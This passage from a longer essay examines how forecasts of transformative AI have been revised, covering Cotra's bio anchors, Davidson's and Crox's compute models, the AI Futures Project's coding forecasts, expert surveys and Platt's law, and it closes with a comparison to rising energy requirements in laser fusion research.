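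Other changes affected the supply of computing. Her 2020 price for a FLOP was nearly ten times too high, partly because large companies pay much less for chips than the rental price she had used. At the rate of progress she assumed, correcting this was equivalent to about eight years of falling hardware prices. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research spending than her trend lines projected.

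DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study raised Cotra's estimated requirement, even though it made training more efficient. It found that, for the best use of a given amount of computing, the number of training examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed it should grow in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. For a model a thousand times larger than those in the earlier experiments, the new exponent calls for four times as many examples as her assumption did.

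A commenter on Cotra's update asked how a better training recipe could make AI harder to build. It couldn't, since developers could still use the old recipe. But Cotra's method fixes the size of the model first, so the better recipe raised the estimated requirement even though the true requirement fell.

Cotra suspected that she was revising her estimates too little, because a large change would make her earlier work look unreasonable. She also noted pressure in the other direction, since most of her social circle already expected AI soon. Her estimates have continued to move earlier. Her 2020 model gave a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2028 and 9% by 2031. In a later informal forecast, she gave about five times those probabilities for the same dates, but for a weaker milestone, so the fivefold figure overstates the change.

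### Davidson's model with new numbers

Tom Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted that AI able to automate the whole economy would arrive in about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on the work of John Crox, who changed two of the model's inputs in 2025.

First, effective compute in the model grew 2.5-fold a year at the start. Epoch AI's measurements by then showed that each year physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient, so Crox raised total growth to about twelvefold a year.

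The second was the requirement, which he cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Davidson's model assumes that AI needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to do all tasks than to do 1% of them. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve they were then a little over five orders of magnitude short of full automation. (Crox counts effective FLOP from 2022 algorithms.)

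His reruns of the model separate the effects of the two changes.

| | Requirement 10^36 FLOP | Requirement 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth of about 12-fold a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The lower requirement makes the date eight years earlier at the old growth rate, but only six years earlier at the new, faster rate. Crox's headline forecast of about 2030 is later than the bottom-right figure because it averages over several scenarios, including ones where growth slows.

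*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures alone, but the table shows that those figures bring the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on the guess that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. His cautious scenario lowers the share to 1% and widens the gap between 1% and full automation to eight orders of magnitude. The requirement then becomes 10^35 FLOP, close to Davidson's starting estimate. If growth is also slower, the date moves to about 2035.

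The lower requirement is also close to Cotra's. Converting 2 × 10^32 FLOP from 2022 to 2020 algorithms multiplies it by nine if algorithms improve threefold a year and by a hundred if they improve tenfold, which gives between 2 × 10^33 and 2 × 10^34. Cotra gave a median of 10^33 for her whole distribution and 3 × 10^34 for her medium-horizon anchor. Crox's number is in the middle of her range even though it was for a harder target, full automation. So the 2025 revision mostly undid the increase Davidson had made in 2023.

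### How fast algorithms improve

If Cotra's requirement was reasonable, her date was wrong mainly because effective compute grew faster than she expected. The growth figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* look inconsistent with Crox's mostly because the forecasts differ.

| | Expected growth a year | Observed growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
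| Crox's update | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

Both observed figures include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The essay multiplies this gain by 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute, and Crox multiplies it by about fourfold growth, so an order of magnitude takes just under a year at either rate. The expected rates differ much more. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, the starting rate in Davidson's interactive model, an order of magnitude takes 2.5 years. At 3.6-fold, the essay's summary of the growth in effective compute that Davidson and Cotra expected, it takes 1.8 years. (This 3.6 is separate from the essay's figure for physical compute.) Over ten orders of magnitude, the difference between the expected rates adds up to seven years.

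The share of the shortfall due to algorithms also depends on the baseline. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the shortfall between 2.5 and 12. Davidson's starting values also underestimated how fast physical compute would grow.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source, the image-recognition study, measured how much less computing later programs needed to match AlexNet. She checked this against linear programming, a standard optimisation method, where the computing needed halved every 13 months. A colleague estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months from Grace's earlier work on six other fields.

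Her reason for assuming slower progress on transformative AI was sensible, but progress turned out to be faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By the time of the study, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while many remained for the most advanced AI. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the gain for language models at about 3 to 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's current best guess is tenfold a year.

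Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. For the lifetime anchor, she allowed about a hundredfold improvement by 2100, since a method that already learns almost as efficiently as a child has little room to improve. Language-model algorithms improved threefold a year, so they gained that much in just over four years.

The tournament forecasters did worse on inputs that were easier to check. Hadshar compared their 2022 forecasts of hardware prices and spending on the largest training run with Epoch AI's estimates from the following year. The forecasts were already wrong, even though they came two years after Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

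Cotra published a spreadsheet that let readers vary each uncertain input and see how much the answer changed, but she entered a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress along each path. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that treating such rates as fixed made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

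### Replacing the brain with coding trends

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, no longer uses the brain to set the requirement. Its forecasters extrapolate the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. This length, which the testing organisation METR measures by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling every few months. The forecasters guess how long a task AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder, their term for an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company.

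The December 2025 model by Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With typical settings, the date for a slightly stronger coding milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research by AI before it can do all coding | about 2 years later |
| New parameter values, mostly for the task-length trend | about 1 year later |
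| Slower growth in computing and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The older model had assumed that improving software never gets harder, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much early AI helps researchers. Correcting such mistakes changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. So a forecast date can move back five years even if hardware hasn't passed any requirement. The last row of the table is also relevant to Cotra's 2022 revision, when a commenter objected that automating researchers wouldn't speed up AI much because large experiments are limited by computing as well as by people.

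The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), instead moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of tasks AI could complete had been growing faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

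Cutting the required length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that moves the date roughly six months earlier, or less if doublings are getting faster, as Kokotajlo expects. His median moved by about a year and a half, and Lifland's moved at least as far without a similar cut, so the faster trend explains most of the change. Still, lowering a requirement because a new model is impressive is subjective, and it deserves as much suspicion as raising one because a model is disappointing.

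Another weakness of basing the requirement on task length is that nobody knows whether each doubling will take about as much progress as the last or less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

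By August the forecasters had partly accepted this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it isn't clear whether any finite task length corresponds to an automated coder, and they add two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level they would expect when AI can do all its coding. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI.

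The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the benefit from AI, defined as uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the benefit doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

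The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought programmers who expected AI to help had avoided taking part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in a survey. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and one of 4 gives autumn 2027. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, although changing the five-month doubling time would widen it.

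All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, already knowing what dates they expected. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing values, but Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift values.

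Overall, their dates moved slightly earlier in August. They also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### Disagreement over the lower estimates

Some critics think Cotra's report deserves less credit than *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it. The essay argues that her strangest anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the most plausible one near the middle. One critic on LessWrong compares this to an economist who forecasts sensible growth on average but gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. Few people would trust that average. The critic accepts that rough estimates can work when each input is within about a factor of two of the truth, since five such errors typically combine to less than a factor of five, but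 Cotra's inputs were far more uncertain.

This is a fair criticism of her precision. But Crox's requirement, which he based on the performance of real AI systems, fell in the middle of her range. That is evidence that the middle was sensible, but only modest evidence, because his figure also depends on a guess.

The critic's other objection is that the requirement counts only training FLOP. Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI has come from letting models compute for longer while answering. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers this change too small to have caused Cotra's error. A commenter who partly defended her added that letting models compute for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

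Even so, the more an AI's ability depends on computing done after training, the less a training requirement helps predict when AI will reach a given level. Lifland and colleagues doubt that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do, and by default they now report their model's progress on an index of benchmark scores.

Other forecasters still expect a wait of many decades. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model, run with inputs from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier questions, themselves expected it even later. The median superforecaster put the chance of economic growth above 15% a year by 2100 at 2.75%, compared with 19% for the median expert. The superforecasters' predictions carry less weight now because they were made before GPT-4,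 and their near-term forecasts of computing had already failed by 2023.

People who expect AI soon also allow for long delays. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that human-level AI would not exist in 2050. In the August update, Brendan Halstead thought the model's probability of nearly 90% by 2035 was too high and lowered his own to 80%.

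The long forecasts could come true if algorithmic progress slows. Crox estimated that energy supplies could start to constrain training runs at about 10^29 physical FLOP, data at about 10^30, and communication within data centres at about 10^31. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2022 to 2030, his requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP falls to about 3 × 10^28 physical FLOP, below all three limits. If they improve by 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, it falls only to about 2.5 × 10^31, above all three.

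## Whether predicted dates recede and whether the target stays fixed

Platt's law is a claim about forecasters in general, so testing it takes many forecasts made at different times. One can plot each predicted year against the year of the forecast. If people always say "thirty years", the predicted date moves one year later each year, and the points follow a line with a slope of one. The slope is zero if people agree on a fixed date, and negative if predicted dates are moving earlier. This slope corresponds to *r′*/*g* in the formula for predicted dates, but anyone can measure it without knowing what hardware requirement the forecasters had in mind.

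By this test, public predictions made up to about 2012 come fairly close to Platt's law, but surveys of AI researchers since 2016 do not. The main date predicted in those surveys hardly changed for six years, then shifted to one 13 years earlier.

### Public predictions up to 2012

The best-known collection, in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), holds 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about partial AI or superintelligence, so the collection mixes easier targets with harder ones.

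Predictions often differed by fifty years, but many put AI about the same number of years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attribute to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One suggested reason is that this range lets forecasters take credit for working on something important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

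Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction. An entry of "expert authority" could mean an expert's bare intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation.

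| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general AI chose the nearer range twice as often as other AI researchers, which suggests that the groups differ, though the samples are small. The difference need not be bias, since anyone who expects general AI soon has more reason to work on it.

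The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, is a cleaned-up version of the same data, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Armstrong's coding rule could turn "within a hundred years" into fifty years. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which the person had said AI was more likely than not, and the median prediction moved from 2030 to 2037.

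AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* comes closest to testing Platt's law directly. The median wait between a prediction and the date it gave was thirty years, the same as Platt's figure. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait was 0.13. Platt's law implies a correlation of zero, because the wait shouldn't depend on when somebody makes the prediction, while a fixed date implies a negative correlation.

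That is only weak evidence for Platt's law. People made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, and a few predicted dates are so distant that the mean is 2067, thirty years after the median. Outliers like these can distort a correlation, so the medians are a better guide. The median is 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. AI Impacts puts the typical spacing between predictions at around twenty years, which would make the slope about 0.9 years per year.

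The slope also depends on who is in the sample. The futurists' median predicted date barely moved, from 2031 in predictions made before 2000 to 2030 in later ones, while the AI researchers' median moved from 1988 to 2051. Each median comes from at most 16 people, and most of the early AI researchers made their predictions several decades before the later ones.

Predicted waits were shorter before 1980. All six predictions in the collection from that period put AI less than thirty years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie had a median of fifty years, although it apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty. People who volunteer a date in public may be those with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements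 did.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably share the faults of the old ones, because 15 predictions that had already failed looked just like the whole collection. But AI Impacts pointed out that the failed predictions are disproportionately short ones, since a fifty-year prediction made in 1990 could not have failed by 2012. If the whole collection still looks the same as the failures, the early and recent predictions must differ. AI Impacts added that a constant wait is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because some reasonable starting beliefs give the same expected wait however much time has passed, as with the exponential forecaster described earlier.

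### Repeated surveys

Surveys that repeat a question to similar people show more clearly how predicted dates change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 round with 2,778 researchers and compares it with one from 2022. Each round asked some people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labor, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each.

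| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The predicted HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. When the question was worded in terms of full automation, the date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. The initial delay was more than four years for every year that passed, much faster than Platt's law predicts. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

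The median predicted date for HLMI did not change, but the date for a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029, as expected if researchers were ruling out early arrival as the years passed. By 2023 that date had moved earlier, to 2027.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than forecasts for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Researchers expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast seems to come more from a general change of outlook than from new estimates of when AI would do specific things.

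The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 12 for the 2016 questionnaire. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for when they would agree, assuming they do so before 2100, was 2050. If we include the 20% chance that they don't, the date with even odds is in the late 2050s.

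The 2050 date and the 2023 survey's 2047 come from different people answering different questions, so it would be a coincidence that the date moved back three years in three years, as Platt's law predicts. The panel has asked one long-range question twice, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

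Superforecasters have probably brought their AGI dates forward too. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. The 2026 panel gave it an 80% chance this century, with a median date of 2047 if it happens, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. The two panels may have defined AGI differently, so the 23-year change is only a rough guide.

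On the forecasting site Metaculus, predicted dates for general AI moved much earlier and then slightly later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026 for a weak form of general AI, about 25 years earlier than the site's forecast in early 2020. By February 2026 the forecast had moved to February 2028. For a more demanding version, a snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of April 2030, and by February 2026 the median was July 2033. The recent shift to later dates looks like Platt's law, but the February 2026 forecast for weak general AI was still more than twenty years earlier than the one from early 2020. The AI Futures forecasts have also moved both ways, and Kokotajlo and colleagues brought theirs forward again in April 2026.

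Since 2022, most of these dates have moved earlier, and recent results suggest that forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

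People who predict early dates have done better in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This supports their view of the benchmark trend but is weaker evidence about 2030, because a forecaster can be right about test scores and wrong about how they translate into work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

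### Forecasters who kept their dates

Kurzweil and Shane Legg are clear exceptions to Platt's law. Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test. That date was thirty years away when he first gave it and three years away by late 2026. Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, has likewise kept his date of 2028 for human-level AI.

A forecaster can keep the same date without good grounds for it. Kurzweil kept his even when he cut his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. People also remember forecasters selectively. Among dozens, some were likely to choose a year that later looked plausible, and few people now discuss those who held firmly to 1990 or 2000.

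### Different targets under similar names

The dates above refer to several different achievements.

| Target | What would count |
|---|---|
| Human-level or strong AI, in Armstrong and Sotala's collection | Cognitive performance comparable to a person's |
| HLMI, in a 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom | Doing most professions at least as well as a typical person |
| HLMI, in the surveys since 2016 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
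| Full automation of labor | Being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply |
| AGI, in the 2026 expert panel | Beating a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
| Transformative AI | Changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did |

Of these terms, only "transformative AI" is defined by its effects. An AI could in principle transform the economy without being able to do every task. Regulation or slow adoption could also limit the effects of an AI that can do every task.

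HLMI and full automation of labor ought to arrive at about the same time, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation 69 years later. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views about the technology. *Futures of Intelligence* goes a little too far in attributing the whole gap to the choice of definition. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the full automation question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

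The estimate also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The survey weights the two equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the published dates also depend on judgement calls about which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

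Small changes in how strictly the target is defined can move a predicted date by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median date for a 50% chance was 25 years away for 90% of tasks and 50 years away for 99%. At the old hardware growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, computing would grow by five orders of magnitude in those extra 25 years. A forecaster who switched from the 90% target to the 99% target could therefore greatly raise the hardware requirement without learning anything new about hardware or brains.

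The survey by Müller and Bostrom differs from later surveys in both its target and its sample. Its definition of HLMI was less demanding than the one in use since 2016. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of its 170 participants, the largest group, came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most-cited authors in AI. Both differences would tend to make its dates earlier than those of later surveys, even if no researcher had changed their mind.

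### Passed milestones

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute text conversation. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. This clearly met Turing's standard, but about 25 years later than he predicted.

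When language models passed the Turing test, that did not settle whether human-level AI had arrived. The test had seemed a good measure of general intelligence because people assumed that only a machine with broad, humanlike abilities could pass it. That assumption was wrong, because language models can hold a convincing short conversation and still lack many of those abilities.

Mathematics provides a more recent case. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution is very hard to date because it depends on insight. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a class that includes the Riemann hypothesis, in 27 years. That was three years later than their date for HLMI, which is inconsistent, since HLMI includes every task that mathematicians do. Todd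 reports that a December 2024 round put the date at about 2054, and he himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

The solutions came much sooner. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

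Three days before the proof came out, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which reports how six recent models did on work done by Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempts. An October version of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included graphic design and planning research projects. Two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led that version with an average of 65%.

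These results are compatible because proving a theorem and doing a researcher's job call for different abilities. A computer can check a proof completely, whereas writing and assessing a research plan both take judgement. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a Millennium problem only after it could do everything else, but the mathematics came first. Under their definition, HLMI hasn't arrived if AI still fails at ordinary office tasks, whatever it has achieved in mathematics.

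### Clarification and goalpost-shifting

Whether a stricter target is fair depends on what the forecaster said earlier and why the target changed. A forecaster who adopted the HLMI definition in 2016 can say in 2026 that the Riemann proof isn't enough, because the definition always required every task. But one who said in 2023 that such a proof would demonstrate human-level AI, and now also demands competent office work, has changed the target. The change can still be reasonable if the forecaster openly explains that experience has shown the proof to be a poor indicator of general ability, as it has. It is goalpost-shifting if the forecaster pretends that the old target never existed, or would have accepted the proof at a more convenient time.

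Grace and colleagues handled their move to a stricter definition well. They based theirs on Müller and Bostrom's, explained that it was more demanding, and warned that earlier surveys should therefore give earlier dates, other things being equal. No AI had met the old definition, so they were not changing it to avoid admitting that one had. Readers could see that the new wording might account for part of a later date.

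Epoch AI's standard has an independent basis because the organisation already expects the same of its human staff. Choosing the tasks involves more judgement. Evaluators naturally move to harder tests once models do well on the old ones, so AI can always look inadequate even as it improves. Keeping some old tasks in each new test would show the improvement.

A target can also drift even if its wording stays the same. "Better than human workers" becomes harder to satisfy if workers get better by using AI. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI avoids this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

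Lowering a target needs the same scrutiny. A company could claim success by leaving out physical work, or by counting tasks that AI can do only at great expense. Cotra said openly in 2022 that she had lowered her target, so readers had no reason to take the change as evidence that the original target needed less computing.

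## Rising requirements in fusion research

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Some physicists try to cause fusion by crushing a pellet of this fuel with lasers, and others by using magnets to confine it as a thin, very hot gas. Laser fusion is the closer parallel to AI hardware because physicists could state the requirement as a single number, the energy of the laser pulse. They raised that number several times while building larger and larger lasers.

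### The kilojoule estimate

A laser-driven pellet has to burn before it flies apart. Whether it does depends on the product of its density *ρ* and radius *R*, which must be about 0.3 grams per square centimetre for ignition. The mass of a sphere is proportional to *ρR*³, or (*ρR*)³/*ρ*², so for a fixed *ρR*, the mass of fuel that the laser must heat is inversely proportional to the square of its density.

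Igniting fuel at its ordinary liquid density takes more than a gigajoule, according to Nuckolls (2007) in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF* (inertial confinement fusion, the technical name for the laser method). Compressing the fuel a thousandfold cuts the energy needed nearly a millionfold, to roughly a kilojoule, which an electric heater uses in about a second.

John Nuckolls and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published simulations of such implosions in 1972. In the best case, a kilojoule of absorbed laser light released a kilojoule of fusion energy, which is break-even. Keith Brueckner, the scientific leader of a company hoping to sell laser fusion, had reached the same figure. But Nuckolls was looking for the limits of performance, so his calculation assumed a perfectly spherical implosion and an ideal pulse of light. The result was also very sensitive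 to instabilities that nobody fully understood.

A power plant needs a gain of about 100, meaning a hundred times as much fusion energy as laser energy. In *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion* (1973), Nuckolls, Emmett and Wood gave separate figures for break-even, net electricity and high gain, and warned that their predicted gains were probably upper limits.

| Date of estimate | Energy | Expected result |
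|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 3 MJ | 50 MJ of fusion energy |
| 1961–62 | 0.1 MJ to several MJ | Break-even |
| 1972–73 | 1 kJ | Break-even in ideal conditions |
| 1973 | 100 kJ | Net electricity, if the laser is 10% efficient |
| 1973 | 1 MJ | A gain near 100 |
| Late 1970s | About 1 MJ | Ignition |
| Late 1980s | 10 MJ | Ignition |
| 1992 | 1 to 2 MJ | Ignition |

(A megajoule, MJ, is a thousand kilojoules. Ignition means that the heat from fusion spreads the burn through the fuel.)

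Livermore passed break-even in 2022 with 2.05 MJ of laser light. This was about two thousand times the 1972 figure, but hardly more than the requirement calculated in the early 1960s, in work that was secret at the time. Much of the apparent drift comes from treating the 1972 figure, which described an ideal case, as a forecast.

### The missing physics

Livermore's Shiva laser produced about 10 kJ. In the late 1970s, physicists aimed its twenty beams into a hohlraum, a tiny metal container whose walls turn laser light into X-rays that compress the fuel pellet. The intense light set off instabilities in the plasma (electrically charged gas) inside the hohlraum. Some of the light bounced back out through the entrance holes, and some of its energy went into very fast electrons that heated the fuel too early. Hot fuel is harder to compress, so it didn't reach the density the physicists wanted.

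The team eventually compressed fuel to a hundred times its liquid density by using larger hohlraums and changing the pulse shape. But they concluded that ignition would need shorter-wavelength light and a laser of around a megajoule.

A pellet's surface also has small bumps that grow as it implodes and can tear it apart. A hotter hohlraum limits their growth by driving the pellet harder, but it requires more intense light, which disturbs the plasma further. A 1990 chart in *Lasers and Inertial Confinement Fusion* puts the upper temperature limit at about 300 electronvolts, or 3.5 million degrees, and shows that the bumps set the lower limit. Ignition is possible between these limits only if the laser has enough energy.

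Physicists had some warning of the plasma instabilities. Ray Kidder, who led Livermore's first laser fusion programme, had argued for going slowly because so little was known about how intense light affects plasma. Nuckolls and his colleague Lowell Wood replied that large experiments were the fastest way to learn, and that ten years of research would cost several times as much as a 10 kJ laser. The 1972 estimate therefore left out a problem that physicists had already identified but could not yet quantify. Shiva's measurements later gave them a better reason to raise the estimate than just the fact that fusion had not been achieved.

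### How larger lasers hid the revision

Laser energy rose quickly, but the estimated requirement rose faster. Campbell (2021) lists the energies of the Livermore lasers. Janus, in the mid-1970s, had two beams of about 100 joules each, which together gave about a fifth of the estimated one-kilojoule requirement. Shiva delivered about 10 kilojoules, but by then the requirement was about a megajoule, a hundred times what Shiva could deliver.

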